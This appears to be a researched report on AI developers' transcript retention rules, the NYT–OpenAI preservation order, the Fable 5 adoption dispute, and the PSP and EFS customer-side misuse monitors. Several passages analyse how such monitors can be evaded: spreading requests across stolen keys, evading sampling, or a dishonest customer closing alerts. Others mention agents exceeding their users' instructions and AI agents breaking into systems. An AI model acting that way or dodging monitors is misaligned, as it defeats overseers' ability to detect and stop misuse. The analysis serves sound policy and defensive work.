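A court can make the 30 days in these arrangements much longer, as happened to OpenAI. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, alleging that it had used millions of Times articles to train AI models without permission. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), the federal court in Manhattan issued a preservation order in May 2025. The Times wanted evidence that people were using ChatGPT to get around its paywall, and deleted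 chats might have contained some.

The order required OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, and to store it separately. It set no end date. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without ZDR. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats and API content within 30 days. Under the order, it kept them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

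The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, clarified on May 27 that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Edu as exempt too. The order also did not affect API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued that the order was far too broad, would be difficult to carry out and conflicted with the GDPR. According to Dataconomy's *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (2025), Stein rejected the engineering and GDPR arguments and emphasized that OpenAI's terms allowed it to preserve data for legal reasons.

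The two sides eventually agreed that the general preservation duty had ended on September 26, after about four and a half months. Their agreement was filed on October 9 as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving new outputs from accounts linked to several dozen web domains identified by the publishers, most of them news sites.

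OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September 2025. The period probably starts before the order because chats that users deleted in April were still waiting for permanent deletion when the order arrived in May. That October, OpenAI therefore still held some conversations that users had deleted before the order existed.

The preservation order did not give the Times access to any chats, which was a separate dispute. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and later 20 million. After Stein ruled on OpenAI's appeal, the company removed or masked names and other private details in the 20 million and gave access to them under tight controls. OpenAI complains that the Times and Wang relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case. This is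 OpenAI's account of its own lawsuit, but it suggests that customers of any large developer could have their conversations used as evidence in court.

### What a promise to delete is worth

OpenAI did not break its written promise during the court order, because it had promised to delete data within 30 days unless the law required otherwise. Anthropic's 30-day rule has the same exception. A lawsuit can therefore suspend a developer's normal deletion period, even for customers who have no part in the case.

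Zero data retention (ZDR) protected customers better than a promise to delete, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. The exemption for Enterprise customers was less secure. OpenAI did store their conversations, which were exempt only because the judge read her order narrowly, and another judge might read a similar order more broadly.

This comparison strengthens the objection to Anthropic's rule. Organizations that gave up ZDR to use Fable moved from the position of OpenAI's ZDR customers in 2025 to that of its ordinary API customers. If a court issued a similar order against Anthropic, a hospital's 200-page file could stay on a server long after the 30 days the hospital had planned for. Willison thought in 2025 that the order put OpenAI at a massive competitive disadvantage, because paying API customers might move to a developer whose retention terms the order did not affect. The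 Decoder reported that OpenAI warned that keeping logs longer, particularly deleted chats, would create new risks of a data breach. Anthropic's customers made much the same argument a year later.

The order lasted less than five months, though, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was not turning the preserved data over to anyone at that time. If customers held the transcripts in their own systems, a judge could still order them to preserve the transcripts, but they would know about the order and could contest it themselves. In 2025, OpenAI's API customers had to rely on OpenAI to argue for them.

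### Legal exceptions to zero data retention

The law can also require a developer to store some of a ZDR customer's content. OpenAI, for example, retains possible child sexual abuse images for review. Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and to preserve what they report for a year. The statute does not require them to search for it, but OpenAI screens images anyway. Reviewing the retained images is an exception to OpenAI's promise that staff do not see ZDR customers' content.

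The exception can affect honest customers, although few people would object to it. A children's hospital might send a model clinical photographs of injuries or of a genital condition. If the system flags one by mistake, OpenAI will store a patient's photograph that the hospital expected it never to keep, and an OpenAI employee may look at it. The hospital should ask beforehand who reviews flagged images and how soon the developer deletes those flagged by mistake.

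The European Union's 2026 amendment could lead to other exceptions. It lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order a company under its direct supervision to retain all data and documents that the office considers necessary to check compliance with the AI Act. "All data" is broad enough to include transcripts, although the office might need only test results and technical files. A developer under such an order could still tell the office that it had no past transcripts from its ZDR customers. It would find a request to start keeping them harder to answer.

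## Customers who declined the strongest model, and what it cost them

From June 9, 2026, customers could use Fable 5 only if they let Anthropic keep their transcripts for 30 days. Few companies said publicly that they had refused, and the best-known case comes from a press report about a company that was selling the model.

### Microsoft

Microsoft offered Fable 5 to customers through its Foundry cloud service and its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. On June 10, The Verge, citing sources, reported that Microsoft was limiting its own employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the retention rule. Babu wrote for Reuters that the concerns were about customer data and confidential information, and that neither company had immediately responded to questions.

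Techzine's *Microsoft is exploring the use of Claude Fable* adds that Fable 5 was missing from Microsoft's employee model catalog, though other Claude models remained. The lawyers were reportedly most concerned about flagged text, which Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep for up to two years. Okemwa's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains the worry that an investigation could expose Microsoft's data to a rival.

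Microsoft sold Fable 5 to customers while keeping it from its own staff. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because customers had to make much the same decision that Microsoft's lawyers were making. Its support page for Microsoft 365 Copilot lists Fable 5 as a preview model that is off until an administrator turns it on. The page warns that Anthropic, not Microsoft, controls the stored data, and advises against using preview models for production work.

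The June reports do not include the outcome of the legal review. Two days after The Verge's story, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone, so there was nothing to approve for almost three weeks. Anthropic's temporary zero data retention (ZDR) option in September would have removed the original objection if Microsoft was eligible. Microsoft was also ending its employees' Claude Code licenses on June 30, reportedly to move them to its own coding tool. Any later drop in its use of Claude would therefore be weak evidence of the retention rule's effect.

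### ARC Prize

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests, and keeps some of the questions secret. A model trained on those questions would score higher without reasoning any better. ARC Prize therefore requires a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement with every developer whose models it tests. In June it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

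ARC Prize has since stopped refusing to test Fable 5. By late November, its *Results* listed the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The entry is dated June 9, but that is the model's release date, and ARC Prize was still declining to test it after that. The most likely explanation is the zero-data-retention (ZDR) option introduced in September, though ARC Prize and the model's developer may have made a private arrangement.

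ARC Prize lost little by refusing, but buyers lost one independent check on Anthropic's claims in the weeks when they were deciding whether the model was worth changing their contracts for.

### Banks and other regulated firms

Regulated firms had the most to lose, but the public evidence about them is vague. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that "many businesses declined to use Fable 5" because of the rule, but it doesn't name them or say how many there were.

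The large banks were involved in the dispute. Help Net Security describes months of talks between Anthropic and eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. They worked out who would have to hold the data and the keys before a systemically important bank could run the strongest models. Anthropic says it consulted every systemically important US bank. This doesn't prove that any particular bank went without Fable 5, because a bank could have negotiated over its confidential code while using the model in a separate workspace for material it was free to share.

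The wait ended for eligible firms on September 1, when Anthropic offered them ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1. Twelve weeks had passed since the launch, but the suspension took up almost three of them, so these firms missed about nine weeks in which other customers could use the model. Firms that did not qualify had to wait until at least November 23, when Anthropic planned to release an early version of its system for keeping transcripts in customers' own cloud accounts, according to Metz.

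### Adoption of Fable 5

Even companies that could accept the rule were slow to buy Fable 5. Ramp, a payments company, tracks spending by 70,000 US businesses. More than two months after the release, Fable 5's share of their spending on Anthropic's tools had leveled off at about 11%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*, which draws on the Financial Times. By then businesses were already spending more on Opus 5, which was released only in late July.

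Fable 5 probably handled less than 11% of the work. Forrester lists its price as $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens. That is double the price of Opus, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If all the other spending had gone to models at the Opus price, Fable 5 would have handled about 6% of the tokens.

Analysts and Anthropic's investors mainly blamed Fable 5's price and older models' ability to do most everyday work. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," said Miles Clements of Accel, a venture capital firm that has invested nearly $1 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came out in July, was also much cheaper.

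The June suspension gave buyers another reason to hesitate, since a company that builds a product on a model needs that model to remain available. Anthropic warned investors that similar government action could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But the Financial Times found that buyers' worry about availability had faded after the relaunch and mattered less than price and performance.

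The evidence that retention reduced sales is weaker. 赵, in *AI商业模式遭冲击*, reports that Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, thought data retention rules had also held Fable 5 back. The article wrongly attributes the rules to the Trump administration, so it may have misreported his point. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists Fable's retention problem as one possible reason for Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth, along with unpopular Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and the time of year.

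Most of the businesses in Ramp's data probably never had a ZDR agreement, so the June rule wouldn't have affected them, yet they still bought mostly cheaper models. The 11% figure is therefore good evidence about the effect of price, but weak evidence about the effect of retention. The figure may also leave out much of what the largest banks spend, because they tend to buy software through negotiated contracts and cloud providers.

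A small share of spending can still pay for valuable work. 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* describes companies that keep the most expensive models for their hardest tasks and send routine work to older Claude models or open Chinese ones. A firm that could not use Fable 5 would then be worse off mainly on its hardest tasks.

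### How much better Fable 5 was

In June, a firm that insisted on zero data retention could use Claude Opus 4.8 or, with OpenAI's approval, GPT-5.5. Fable 5's lead over them depended heavily on the test.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects several early results. Fable 5 came first on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten tests, and scored 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled without a fallback, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, so a firm that moved to it would have lost nothing on that test.

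The gap was wider on at least one coding benchmark. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 searched code, ran tests and read logs in parallel, while Opus 4.8 read one file at a time. The benchmark is Mercor's own, and Mercor sells data and evaluations to AI developers, but the result fits Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 does best on long and complex jobs.

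Better substitutes soon arrived. ARC Prize's results show how quickly, and include two open-weight models that a firm could run on its own machines.

| Model | Date listed | Use without developer retention | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | From September, for eligible customers | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | With OpenAI's approval | 97.5% | 92.5% |
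| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 16 | On the customer's own machines | 94.5% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | Yes, for customers with ZDR | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | September 10 | On the customer's own machines | 94.5% | 72.9% |

On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.6 overtook Fable 5 one month after Fable's release, and Opus 5 did so two weeks later. Because of the suspension, other customers had used Fable 5 for only 26 days before Opus 5 came out. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles, though, so a bank that wanted Fable 5 to rewrite an old payments system would learn little from the scores about how well Opus 5 could do that job.

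### Why a benchmark gap is not a measure of lost work

Fable 5's refusals lowered its scores much more in some subjects than in others. Vals AI, another testing company, scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable refused and once counting each refusal as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A chemist who gave up ZDR for Fable 5 would therefore often have received answers from Opus 4.8, which she could already use under ZDR, while a bank programmer would have got nearly all of Fable's ability.

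A benchmark score also leaves out what people do after a failure. Suppose one model succeeds at a task 80% of the time and another 70%, and a programmer can see at once when a fix has not worked. If she retries once after a failure and the attempts are independent, the success rates rise to 96% and 91%. The retry halves the gap between the models but adds some waiting.

Long jobs can instead widen the gap between models. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the job about 82% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 96% of the time completes it about 66% of the time. A two-point difference on a short test becomes a difference of about 15 points on the whole job.

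### Putting a price on the loss

A firm can make a rough estimate of what it gives up by multiplying the number of tasks, the value of each one and the difference in success rate between the barred model and its substitute:

loss = tasks × value per task × (success rate of barred model − success rate of substitute)

In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 tasks a month, each worth $200 if it succeeds. The barred model succeeds 80% of the time and the substitute 70%. With the substitute, the firm completes 100 fewer tasks and loses $20,000 a month.

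The result changes a great deal if the substitute cannot do some of the tasks at all.

| What the substitute can do | Calculation | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at 70% of all tasks | 1,000 × $200 × 0.10 | $20,000 |
| Cannot do 100 of the tasks, succeeds at 70% of the rest | (900 × $200 × 0.10) + (100 × $200 × 0.80) | $34,000 |
| Cannot do any of the tasks | 1,000 × $200 × 0.80 | $160,000 |

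In the middle row, the 100 impossible tasks make up a tenth of the work but nearly half of the loss. A firm deciding whether to push for access should therefore look first for jobs that its current model never finishes, which can't be identified from an average success rate.

The real loss can be smaller than the formula's estimate. If an employee can finish each failed task for $120, the first firm loses $12,000 a month rather than $20,000. If only 300 of its 1,000 tasks contain text it isn't allowed to share, it can send the other 700 to the barred model from a separate workspace, which cuts the original $20,000 loss to $6,000.

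The substitute is also cheaper. If it costs $5 per task and the stronger model costs $10, the same ratio as Opus to Fable, the firm saves $5,000 a month, which reduces its loss from $20,000 to $15,000. For a task worth only $20, a success rate ten points higher is worth $2, less than the extra $5 the stronger model costs. A firm that does only such tasks loses nothing by declining the stronger model, and would not have bought it anyway. Many of the businesses in Ramp's data may be in that position.

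A firm losing $20,000 a month would have lost a little over $40,000 during the nine weeks that eligible firms missed. Notifying clients and renegotiating contracts could easily cost a large bank more than that, so waiting was sensible for a firm in the first row of the table, but much harder to justify for one in the last row. Firms with high-value tasks that only Fable 5 could finish had the strongest reason to accept retention for part of their work or to press Anthropic for an exemption.

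### Moving to a rival or an open-weight model

A customer that declines Fable 5 will usually give the work to another model, and the public's safety then depends partly on which one. If the customer uses an Opus model under ZDR, which Anthropic's policy allows, it loses some capability, but Anthropic's classifiers still check each request.

A customer's move to OpenAI undermines the rule more. From July, approved customers could use GPT-5.6 under ZDR, and on some tests it was at least as capable as Fable 5. A criminal who later stole such a customer's key would have a comparably strong model, and OpenAI would have no stored transcripts in which to find a pattern of misuse. The switch would therefore cancel most of the safety gain that Anthropic hoped to get from retaining that customer's transcripts.

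Engadget links Anthropic's later change of policy to OpenAI's ZDR announcement in August, which came one day before Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was working on an alternative. Anthropic had already spent months designing the alternative with banks, so OpenAI's announcement cannot have started the project, though it may have made Anthropic more willing to grant the temporary exemption.

Open-weight models raise a different problem, because no developer checks the requests of a customer that runs one on its own machines. These models were behind Fable 5 in 2026, but it is hard to say by how much. On ARC-AGI-2, an October update brought DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 78.1%, 11 points below Fable 5's 89.2%. By late November, no model from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, had matched Fable 5's score in ARC Prize's tests, which puts them more than five months behind on that measure.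 On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Kimi K3, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were statistically tied.

If a rule requiring stored transcripts drives attackers to another model, its effect on misuse depends on whether they can do the same harm there. In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers using Fable 5, 20 succeed without stored transcripts and 10 succeed with them. If the rule drives 40 of the attackers to an open-weight model, 6 of the remaining 60 succeed. The rule still reduces the total unless at least 14 of the 40 succeed elsewhere. That would be a success rate of 35%, compared with 20% on Fable 5 without stored transcripts. Such a rate is possible for simple attacks, because an open-weight model has no outside classifier to get past. It is unlikely for attacks that need the skill of a Mythos-class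 model until open-weight models catch up.

Most customers who leave are not attackers, and their leaving can prevent one kind of misuse. If a bank runs an open-weight model on an isolated internal network, a thief with a stolen key must also get into that network to use the model. Misalignment remains a risk, because an agent running on the bank's own machines can still exceed its instructions, and no developer will be able to notice.

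Some firms will not take this route. Microsoft does not let its employees use DeepSeek because of concerns about data security and Chinese propaganda, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). Running a downloaded model locally addresses much of the security concern but not the concern about propaganda. The firm must also supply its own classifiers, store its own transcripts and find people who can recognize an attack in them.

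## Monitoring with transcripts the developer does not hold

A firm that runs an open-weight model has to do all its own monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed to share the monitoring of their models with their customers. The customer would store the transcripts, and the developer's software would search them for signs of an attack. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on August 19, 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. Both companies hoped to catch attacks spread over many requests without letting their own staff read the transcripts.

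### Three requests from a stolen key

Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and uses it to prepare an attack on a freight company's network. On Monday he asks the model about a known weakness in the freight company's remote-access software. On Thursday he asks how administrators usually set up that software, and the following Tuesday he asks which actions a common security tool would record. Only someone who sees all three questions and knows that the bank has no reason to access that network is likely to suspect him.

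Under ordinary ZDR, the developer would check each question separately, answer it and discard the text. PSP keeps some of the text. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's guide for customers, explains that the system stores a prompt and its answer if a safety classifier flags them or a sampling policy selects them. It encrypts the record and writes it to the bank's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, set to expire after 30 days. The bank may not set its storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy. If the bank turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record.

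OpenAI's automated system can then examine related records together. If it connects the thief's questions, OpenAI receives an alert that gives only the type of activity and its severity. The bank gets the full alert and looks up the requests in its own systems. Its analysts find that no employee sent them and cancel the key. OpenAI uses its limited alert to decide whether to act against the account, so it may already have cut off access.

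All of this depends on the questions reaching the store. If the classifier flags none of them, they can only get there through sampling. At a hypothetical sampling rate of 10%, the chance that at least two of the three are stored is about 3%. A campaign of 300 requests would leave about 30 records, so sampling works much better against long campaigns than short ones. OpenAI can improve the odds with a classifier that flags anything remotely relevant, but that means storing more of the bank's text.

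EFS stores more from the start. According to Metz, customers must still keep the prompts and answers from Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, but in their own cloud accounts and under their own keys. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told her that the cloud service runs Anthropic software that makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored text.

The scan would have access to all three of the thief's questions. If the software connects them, it creates a report called a Safety Case. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* lists the report's contents as the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the suspicious transcripts. The report contains none of the transcripts' text. The bank's analysts open the transcripts, cancel the key and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic has received its own alert and some metadata, but cannot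 open the transcripts.

The bank decides how to respond to a Safety Case. Anthropic can presumably still suspend the bank's access, because its usage policy and enforcement systems apply even to customers with ZDR. Anthropic has not made clear how serious an alert must be before it suspends a customer whose text it cannot read.

Neither developer learns the freight company's name from its alert. When Anthropic found in July that its models had broken into real computer systems, it could contact the affected organizations because it held the transcripts. Under PSP or EFS, only the bank could warn the freight company, and the bank might hesitate to admit that a criminal had used its stolen key.

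| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer stores | Transcripts that a classifier refers or a sample includes, for 30 days | Transcripts from Mythos and Fable models, for 30 days |
| Where | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | Customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| Who holds the keys | Customer can add a key that OpenAI does not have | Customer |
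| What the automated system reads | Prompts and answers from related requests | Stored prompts and answers |
| What the developer receives | Category and severity of the alert | An alert and metadata |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case that identifies the transcripts |
| Who investigates | Customer, which may share text with OpenAI | Customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
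| Who can suspend access | OpenAI | Presumably Anthropic, though the customer decides how to respond to a case |
| Availability in late November | Phased rollout since September 22 | Public beta for eligible customers since November 23 |

### How far the companies had got by December

OpenAI kept to its September schedule for starting the rollout. By late November, its page on API data listed ZDR with PSP separately from ordinary ZDR and required customers who chose it to set up their own storage. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for September. The page cites an appendix of that paper, so OpenAI had produced it by late November, but the citation does not show whether it met the September date.

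PSP has the same gaps as ZDR. OpenAI's main services for generating text are eligible, but its services for storing files, processing requests in large batches and running hosted agents are not. A bank that wanted OpenAI to host a long-running agent would therefore have to let OpenAI keep some of its data, even with PSP switched on.

EFS entered public beta on November 23, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested it privately. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that it works on Anthropic's own platform, including the version sold through Amazon Web Services, and on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. On Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon could therefore use Fable without approving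 another company to hold its data. The need for that approval had been one of the main obstacles in June.

Microsoft's customers have to wait, because the beta included neither support for Microsoft Foundry nor storage on Azure, both of which Anthropic had promised in September. Anthropic also decides who gets access, and its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that filling it in does not guarantee access.

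Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and says it does not change the model's behavior, price or rate limits. Customers pay their cloud provider for storing, reading and writing data and for managing keys. Turow expects these fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already spend on cloud storage. Customers will probably spend more on staff time, since someone has to read the alerts.

### Anthropic did not drop its retention rule

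Several reports in September suggested that the rule was gone. Willing (2026) called the change a reversal in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, but also explained that EFS would store data under the customer's control. The Stack reported more accurately that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

In November, Anthropic still listed retention for at least 30 days as the default for every covered model. Eligible customers may use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 under ZDR for a limited time, until they can move to EFS. They may do so only for their own internal business applications, though Anthropic can agree terms that let the makers of certain products built on Claude offer the option to their business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, for example if it finds misuse.

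A bank that accepts this option is exempt only until it moves to EFS, when it must again keep 30 days of transcripts. "Zero data retention" in EFS means only that Anthropic retains nothing. Convective makes the same point about PSP, which moves the retention into storage that the customer owns. If the bank has promised its clients that nobody will keep a second copy of their files, storing the transcripts may break that promise, even though the bank itself holds them. The bank must also protect the stored transcripts from theft and may have to produce them in a lawsuit.

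Many customers have no exemption. The June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, and PSP excludes OpenAI's consumer plans. A solo lawyer with an ordinary subscription gets neither system, despite having the same duty of confidentiality as a large firm.

The temporary option is also evidence about how much Anthropic needed the retention rule. In its August Risk Report, quoted by Axios, the company called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Weeks later it waived retention for large companies, although keys stolen from them were one of its main worries. For the twelve weeks before the EFS beta, Anthropic had no routine store of these customers' text to search for such attacks. It could argue that it knew who these customers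 were and that limiting use to internal applications kept out most strangers. Still, it evidently thought the risk tolerable for a few months, which makes "essential" look too strong for these customers.

### A customer that investigates itself

EFS and PSP work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's key, the bank wants to stop him and can find out within minutes whether an employee sent a request. The bank is also the victim when an agent it uses misbehaves. EFS looks for agents that go beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Because the bank owns the database, it is better placed than Anthropic to know whether the agent had permission.

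Anthropic acknowledges that a person is still useful for confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms, but many regulated firms told it that this person had to be one of their own staff, already trained and cleared to see the material.

The arrangement fails if the wrongdoer controls the investigation. The head of the bank's security team could use the model to steal from the bank's clients, then close the Safety Case as a false alarm. A whole company could use agents to break into a competitor's network, and its analysts would not want to report the attack.

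Both companies partly address this problem. They choose which customers get ZDR, and the alert goes to the developer as well as the customer, so a dishonest customer cannot suppress it. If a customer's account kept producing severe cyber alerts, the developer could suspend it without reading any transcripts.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models and replace it with one of two arrangements. Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores the customer's text encrypted on its own infrastructure, and its staff do not read it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

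Safety Retention is a sensible but slow response to a customer under suspicion. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a guilty customer time to stop or move to another model. The power also doesn't let OpenAI's staff read the earlier text in the customer's storage. For honest customers, the clause means that OpenAI's ZDR is conditional too. A bank that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in June to keep ZDR could still lose it, though only after a decision about that specific bank.

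A dishonest customer might also tamper with the store. Under PSP, OpenAI would probably notice missing records, because its index shows where they should be. A customer that withdrew its encryption keys would stop the automated system from reading anything, but the developer could suspend access in response.

Lack of skill will probably be a more common problem than dishonesty. Help Net Security wrote of EFS that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Wells Fargo has people who can recognize the early stages of an attack in transcripts. A company with 40 employees and a part-time IT contractor may not, and an alert that arrives on a Friday evening could sit unread until Monday. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point about OpenAI in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), saying that ZDR moves the burden of investigating an incident but does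 not remove it. He added that PSP detects misuse but does not give a company a full forensic record, which OpenAI never claimed it would.

Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Large companies usually have the staff to review alerts. If Anthropic extends EFS to smaller firms, some will need to hire an outside security company to read the alerts, and that company will see text the firms did not want to show Anthropic.

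### False alarms

A customer can often judge an alarm better than the developer could. When a bank's security team tests the bank's network by attacking it, the attack looks like a break-in to an Anthropic reviewer, but the bank's analyst can check whether a test was scheduled.

The developer cannot check the customer's judgment. Suppose that customers send back 100 Safety Cases and mark 95 of them as false alarms. The classifier may be poor, or busy analysts may be closing cases without reading them. Anthropic could find out by reading a sample of the transcripts, but it does not hold them, so it has to rely on its customers' labels. It has also promised not to use their stored text to train its classifiers. Anthropic will therefore fix false alarms more slowly under EFS, and honest customers will see more of them.

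Mistakes matter more when the developer itself acts on an alert. For example, OpenAI might suspend a law firm over a severe cyber alert when the firm was only analyzing malware used against a client. OpenAI lets customers appeal and share relevant information, but the transcript that would clear the firm may be privileged, and the firm may need the client's permission to show it to anyone. So the most secretive customers, who have the best reasons to want PSP, would find it hardest to prove their innocence.

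The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives. OpenAI could reduce the harm from them by warning the customer before it suspends anyone, except in the most severe cases, and by accepting a signed statement from the customer's own investigator. Either step would also give a guilty customer more opportunity to evade enforcement.

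### Attacks spread across several customers

When Anthropic held the transcripts, it could compare text from different customers. Under EFS, each customer's text is stored in a separate account under separate keys. The software can connect requests from many sessions and users inside one bank, but an attacker with keys from ten companies leaves only a tenth of the evidence in each account.

Anthropic illustrates the need for EFS with an operation from its September threat report, in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and carried stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation targeted roughly 50 organizations. EFS would have a good chance of connecting the agents if they all used one customer's account, but if the attacker gave each agent a key from a different company, each customer might see only a few ordinary requests.

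The developer can still compare alerts from all its customers, but the alerts contain too little information for a useful comparison. If the attacker in the earlier worked example spread his 300 requests over ten customers, Anthropic would have to pick out his three flags from the roughly 300 that a thousand honest accounts produce. It would have only the flags' times and categories, which would not show that the three concerned the same target.

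One possible remedy is for the software to send Anthropic a scrambled code for each target's name or web address. If ten customers' alerts contained the same code, Anthropic would know that they involved the same target. However, Anthropic could identify the target by scrambling a list of known company names and looking for a match. A law firm advising on a secret takeover would not want Anthropic to be able to learn which company its client hoped to buy.

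EFS keeps one advantage of central storage. When Anthropic discovers a new attack method, it can presumably update the scanning software so that the next scan checks for it in up to 30 days of past transcripts in every customer's account. PSP allows a less thorough search of past transcripts, because the customer has only the records that OpenAI's older classifier referred or that the sample included.

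### Software that customers cannot inspect

The developer's software has to decrypt and read the transcripts to search them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes "Our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it". The bank must trust that the software sends out only a category or a Safety Case, and that nobody has added a way for it to send the text.

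The bank sets the access policies for the store and can use its audit log to see which records the software opened and when. If something looks wrong, the bank can withdraw the keys. But the log does not show what the software did with the text after decrypting it.

Publishing the software would let customers check it, but attackers could then study the detection rules and write requests that avoid them. Neither company had disclosed its specific criteria by early September. This secrecy is reasonable up to a point, but it leaves customers unable to tell whether an alert came from a sensible rule or a bad one.

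Confidential computing can solve part of the problem by running the software in a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot look into. Before the customer releases its keys, the processor sends it a signed fingerprint of the software, a step called remote attestation. If the fingerprint matches a version that an independent auditor has approved, the customer knows that this version is running without seeing the code.

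In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such techniques can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He leads the OpenAI team that works on them, so he has an interest in their success, but he also names problems with them, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each update changes the software's fingerprint, so the auditor must approve the software again. If that takes two weeks, customers go two weeks without protection against the latest attacks. If the developer can skip the audit in an emergency, customers again have to trust the developer.

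No outside body appears to have tested either system. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found in September that neither company had published an independent audit, and the November reports on the EFS beta mention none. Those reports quote praise from customers such as Cisco, whose engineer Omar Santos welcomed the chance to keep data under the company's own keys. This praise is good evidence that EFS answers the objection about custody, but it doesn't show how many attacks the system catches. Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible, because security teams have worked with signals derived from data for a generation, but that verifying it is the hard part.

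Auditors would need to test privacy and detection separately. To test privacy, they could inspect the code and try to make it leak a transcript. To test detection, they could simulate campaigns from willing customers' accounts, some using a single account and some spread across several, and count the alerts. The results for campaigns spread across several accounts would be especially useful, because they would show how much detection Anthropic gave up by agreeing not to hold the transcripts.

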